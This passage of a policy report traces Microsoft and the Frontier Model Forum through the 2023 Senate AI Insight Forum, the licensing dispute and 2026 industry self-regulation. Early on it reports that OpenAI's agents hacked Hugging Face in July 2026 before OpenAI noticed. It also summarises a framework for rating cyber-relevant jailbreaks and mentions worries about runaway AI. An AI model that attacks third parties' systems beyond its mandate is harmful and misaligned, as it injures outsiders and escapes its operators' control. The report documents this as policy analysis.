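On 12 May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief that distinguished the Forum's own information-sharing work from two other ways of handling AI risks. In incident reporting, a company tells an authority about an event within a set time after it happens. In incident response, the company's own teams and the people affected contain the damage and recover from it. The Forum warned that confusing the three could produce mechanisms that do none of these jobs well.

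Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

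No public evidence shows that the Forum played any part in the response. Its publications list of 10 September includes nothing on the attack, and its brief on security practices for AI agents came out on 3 June, before the attack became public. OpenAI shared what it had learned in its own public technical report. The members may have exchanged more in private, since the agreement covers both hacking and autonomous behaviour. But Hugging Face, the victim, was not a member, so it was outside the one channel designed for this kind of information.

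The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in autumn 2026, describes a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The method combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Companies can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. Crampton endorsed the method for Microsoft, saying it "lays important groundwork" for a shared approach. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. The method deals with people who misuse models, so it would not have addressed the main problem in July, when OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

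### Companies writing their own rules

On the day the Forum launched, Confino (2023) described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly the first true AI lobby, and raised the concern that the companies might have undue influence over future rules. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told him that any organisation trying to influence policy could count as a lobby, and that a company that meets with policymakers does so on behalf of its shareholders.

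Fagan also offered a defence, arguing that developers know how they built a model, what data they used and what it produced, while regulators will always be behind. Policymakers therefore have to use the companies' knowledge, but they also have the power to make the rules. In Fagan's view, policymakers, not the companies, are responsible for making sure that industry advice does not lead to lax policy.

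The September 2026 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that the Forum "does not engage in lobbying". Under Fagan's broad definition, it does lobby. By that month it had submitted five comments to the government, and Meserole (2026) had testified before a House subcommittee. This form of influence is fairly open, because the comments all responded to official drafts or requests for information, and the Forum published them, so critics can read and answer them. Members also remain free to lobby separately, as TIME said Microsoft had done over the EU's AI Act.

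The Forum could have more influence through definitions and thresholds. If its members agree on when a model becomes dangerous and a regulator later adopts their answer, they will have written part of the rule without lobbying for it. Yet some of this work does need the members' expertise. Microsoft's licensing proposal, for instance, included the option of a threshold based on computing power, which would require an agreed way to count it. In May 2024, the Forum published a brief on measuring training compute. Such technical help is easier to defend than letting the same companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The Forum has no advisory board, so outsiders have little say over where it sets that limit.

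Fagan's defence also depends on policymakers using their power, and in 2026 the companies acted without them. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Two days earlier Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needed guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them".

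According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body, but planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. These tasks are close to what the four companies had promised the White House in 2023. Three of them wanted a new organisation, which suggests they did not think the Forum could do the job.

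Stan does not name Microsoft among the planners. Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's model development, was calling for laboratories to coordinate and to disclose "how capable your models are to responsible third parties". But Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that he declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any upcoming safety pact.

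## The Senate's AI Insight Forum of 13 September 2023

Seven weeks after the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, Nadella attended the first of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held these closed meetings with fellow senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. More than 20 guests spoke to more than 60 senators, making it a larger meeting than the one at the White House in May, where four chief executives met ten officials.

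### Why Schumer wanted a forum

In an ordinary hearing, members of one committee question a few witnesses in public. According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), Schumer argued in June 2023 that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later explained that AI did not fall within any single committee's jurisdiction. They also wanted developers, researchers and critics to challenge one another directly.

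The forums supplemented the hearings. Smith testified at a public hearing the day before the first forum, and Schumer promised in his prepared remarks that committees would "lead the way" once senators had listened and learned (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*).

Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer said over 60 senators came, while Miller puts the number above 65. Senators other than the two moderators weren't allowed to ask questions, so they couldn't press Nadella on anything he said.

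### Who took part

The press counted 22 participants, but the Senate's list has 31 names. The difference is probably that nine organisations sent a second person. The list includes Smith as well as Nadella from Microsoft, and Nick Clegg, head of global affairs, as well as Zuckerberg from Meta. The working group does not explain its list, but if each organisation had one speaking place, Microsoft's three minutes probably went to Nadella rather than Smith. The list also includes Bill Gates, as Microsoft's former chief executive.

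Altman, Pichai, Musk and Huang also attended. Unlike the May meeting, this one included critics of the industry, among them union presidents, civil rights leaders and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms. Still, Miller estimates that around 60% of attendees were public figures from well-known technology companies.

### What Nadella said

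One remark by Nadella survives, in a statement that Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, posted after the meeting. She said he had probably given the best description of how the government should respond to AI. According to the committee's *Cantwell Reacts to Senate Artificial Intelligence Forum*, he said that people should not think of AI as running on autopilot, and that "it will be much better implemented with copilots".

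Cantwell was in the room and wrote the same day, so her account is good evidence that Nadella said something close to this. The remark is weak evidence of what he wanted from Congress, because it is about how to use AI, with a person in control, and is compatible with a strict law, a loose one or none. It also repeats the name of the product Microsoft was selling, Copilot. Nadella used the same contrast on CNBC, where he described the AI behind news feeds and search as belonging to an "autopilot era" (Synthedia's *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot*).

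Nothing else from his three minutes is on record. Jalonick and O'Brien report what attendees told them about Musk, Zuckerberg, Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, but nothing about Nadella. There is no written statement from him either. The working group later published links to speakers' statements from the other eight forums, including those of three Microsoft employees who spoke about the workforce, elections and national security, but it published none from the first forum.

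### The show of hands

Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. "Every single person raised their hands, even though they had diverse views," he told reporters afterwards (Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT*). Cantwell gave the same account.

If both are right, Nadella raised his hand. That agrees with what he told TIME in May, that he expected regulation to follow. But the question was so broad that saying yes committed nobody to a particular law, and it would have been awkward for an executive to say no in front of most of the Senate. Krishna, who opposed the licences that other companies wanted, must have raised his hand too.

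The working group later described the point of agreement differently, writing that all the attendees saw an important role for government in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". A company that mainly wanted research money could agree with that more easily than with regulation.

### The dispute over licences

Smith had argued Microsoft's case publicly on 12 September, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. He appeared with Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, as a photograph in Miller's *Transcript* (2023) shows. The Seattle radio station KUOW reported that Microsoft proposed a national licensing programme for AI products in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. Smith compared it to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)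 must certify a new Boeing plane before an airline can buy it.

Blumenthal and Hawley had just proposed a similar plan, in which a new oversight authority could audit certain AI systems for harms before granting a licence. Smith welcomed their framework in his written testimony.

Krishna took the opposite view. "We should not create a licensing regime for AI," he planned to tell the senators, according to a preview that IBM gave reporters (Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023)). Like the smaller competitors who had objected in July, he thought licences would favour large, well-funded companies. He wanted the government to regulate AI's risks instead of its algorithms, and to hold accountable both the companies that create AI and those that deploy it. Attendees confirmed to Jalonick and O'Brien that he opposed licences during the forum.

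One central disagreement is whether the government should approve models or regulate their uses. Smith's comparison works well for an AI system with a defined job, such as helping to run a power grid, because inspectors know what to test, but less well for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to draft emails and another to write software. Krishna's approach handles that variety better, but some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that applies only after someone uses it that way comes too late.

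The other main question is whether licences would reduce competition. Boeing is an awkward example for Smith here, since very few companies can build large airliners, partly because of certification. IBM also had an interest in the question, because it was not one of the four companies the White House had treated as leaders in May, and licences might have made it harder to catch up. But the largest companies weren't alone in wanting licences, since Hawley, one of their harshest critics in the Senate, wanted them too.

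It is not known whether Nadella spoke about any of this. Smith's testimony and Microsoft's July paper made the company's position clear, but no account of the forum describes Nadella taking either side in the argument with Krishna.

### The other disagreements

Some guests wanted Congress to create a new agency for AI, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as NIST. Musk said during a break that it was important "to have a referee", and he thought a new agency was likely.

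Zuckerberg raised the question of closed models versus open ones, which anyone can download and modify. He told reporters that open models help level the playing field. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests, and Meta had released its Llama 2 model free of charge in July. Musk and Schmidt warned of threats to humanity's existence. Raji said she tried to draw attention to harms already happening.

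Attendees seem to have agreed more on testing. Fortune (2023) reported that one attendee, who spoke anonymously because of the forum's rules, described broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. No company made a new promise, and Miller notes that nobody proposed any voluntary commitments.

### Objections to the closed doors

Senator Elizabeth Warren attended but complained that the press was not allowed in. She told Axios that the technology companies were getting "special treatment" and objected that senators had to sit and listen without asking questions. Hawley refused to go. He called the event a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and said he did not see why Congress should invite monopolists to advise it and then shut out the public.

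Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the guest list. She estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Raji, who attended, was less critical, saying the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be". She said the real test was whom the senators would listen to afterwards.

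Schumer replied that senators needed experts to help them with a highly technical subject. He compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing. The need for expertise is a good reason to invite Nadella, but it doesn't explain why the public could not hear him. Altman had testified about AI in an open hearing in May, and Smith had done so the day before the forum.

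The working group's argument about candour is better, since executives may admit more in private and rivals may argue more freely. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said she had expected little and "learned a lot". But senators could have kept the discussion private and still published opening statements, as they did for the later forums. Anyone can check Smith's testimony against what Microsoft did next, but Nadella's contribution is known only from Cantwell's quotation because senators published no opening statements from this forum.

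### Nadella on keeping control of AI

Nadella said much more in public the following month. On 17 October 2023, he received an award in Berlin from the German publisher Axel Springer, whose chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, interviewed him on stage. The setting was friendly, but Döpfner asked about Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Nadella answered that losing control of a very powerful technology would be a problem and that people were right to worry about it. He described the worry as a thought experiment about an AI that improves itself without human intervention, and asked what such a system would decide to do. He thought many steps remained before that point. He also said developers should think about unintended consequences while designing a system, before those consequences reach the public.

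Nadella was confident because people had learned to manage cars and planes with "lots of rules, lots of regulations, and a lot of safety standards", quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft's CEO on one of the biggest philosophical questions about AI* (2023). In an automatic transcript of the talk on Dailymotion, he mentions the FAA, the agency in Smith's comparison a month earlier. Smith had used aviation to argue for approval before sale, while Nadella used it to show that regulation can work and did not say that AI developers should need a licence.

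He also approved of the American and European approaches, and named the EU's AI Act. In May he had told TIME he was not familiar with what Microsoft might be doing to influence that law.

Insider (now Business Insider) published a longer interview between Nadella and Döpfner on 22 October. According to Techzine, Nadella said a successful "regime of control" over AI would need global cooperation like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. He wanted China to take part because it, too, should care about "the runaway AI problem", whatever its political system (The Washington Times (2023)).

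This went further than anything he is known to have said at the White House or in the Senate, since it implies some control above the national level. In the passages that Techzine and The Washington Times quote, Nadella does not address the hard part, which is what an AI agency would inspect and whether it could stop anyone. Inspectors can measure uranium, but a trained model is a file that people can copy, so an AI agency would probably have to watch data centers and chips.

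The Washington Times pointed out that excluding China from AI development would not help Microsoft, which has its largest research center outside the United States there. Days earlier, intelligence chiefs from the United States and four allies had warned about Chinese theft of technology. Nadella's argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's motives, though. If an AI system could escape human control, rules that excluded China would leave a large gap.

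Döpfner also asked whether AI was conscious. Nadella said scientists were still working out how language models make their predictions, so companies had to keep human judgment involved when deploying them. "And we must not lose control," he added. He made the same point more mildly in the Senate with his "copilot" remark.

By December, Nadella was talking about how widely people had adopted AI, telling NPR that they would look back on 2023 as the year "we started using AI" (Michigan Public, 2023).

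### What came of the forums

The last two forums took place on 6 December 2023, and Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. In May 2024 the working group published a roadmap of ideas for the committees to consider. The table compares the roadmap with the positions Microsoft took in July 2023.

| Microsoft in July 2023 | The senators' roadmap of May 2024 |
|---|---|
| License developers of highly capable models, and their data centers, through a new regulator | No licences and no new regulator; committees should work out when to require testing before release |
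| Preferably define those models by what they can do | Base any rules about risk on what systems can do, with substitute measures where tests fall short |
| Exchange information about threats | Explore whether AI companies and the government need a center for sharing information |
| Mark AI-generated images with their origin | Consider a law that encourages software makers to provide this information |
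| Explore joining a pilot for a national AI research resource | Authorise the resource in law and fund it |
| Require companies to know their customers, and create a public registry of high-risk systems | Neither proposal appears |

Microsoft's most demanding proposal therefore disappeared, while several of its easier ones remained in some form. The senators were firmest about money, and wanted annual government spending on AI innovation outside defence to reach at least $32 billion as soon as possible, a figure one speaker had raised at the first forum. On safety, they mostly asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "investigate".

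The omission of a regulator isn't surprising. Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican speaker of the House, had said before the first forum that a new AI agency was not needed, and Young said he had joined the effort partly to keep Congress from acting more broadly than it had to. By the end of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on American competitiveness in AI. He said in his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), that AI could become the most useful tool for people ever invented. He asked senators to speed up federal permits for the energy projects that AI needs and to open more government data for training, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). In 2023, by contrast, he had wanted the government to approve AI systems before companies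 could sell them.

The two requests are compatible, and a hearing about competitiveness would naturally bring out the second, but the topic doesn't explain the change in tone as well. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Smith, Altman and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave all urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong saw this as a notable shift for some industry leaders and gave Altman as the example. Smith's position had also moved far from the Boeing comparison.

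In September 2026, Nadella welcomed a deliberate pace and embedded evaluators. Neither needs a new law, so his support for them does not show whether he or Microsoft still wants the licensing regime of 2023.
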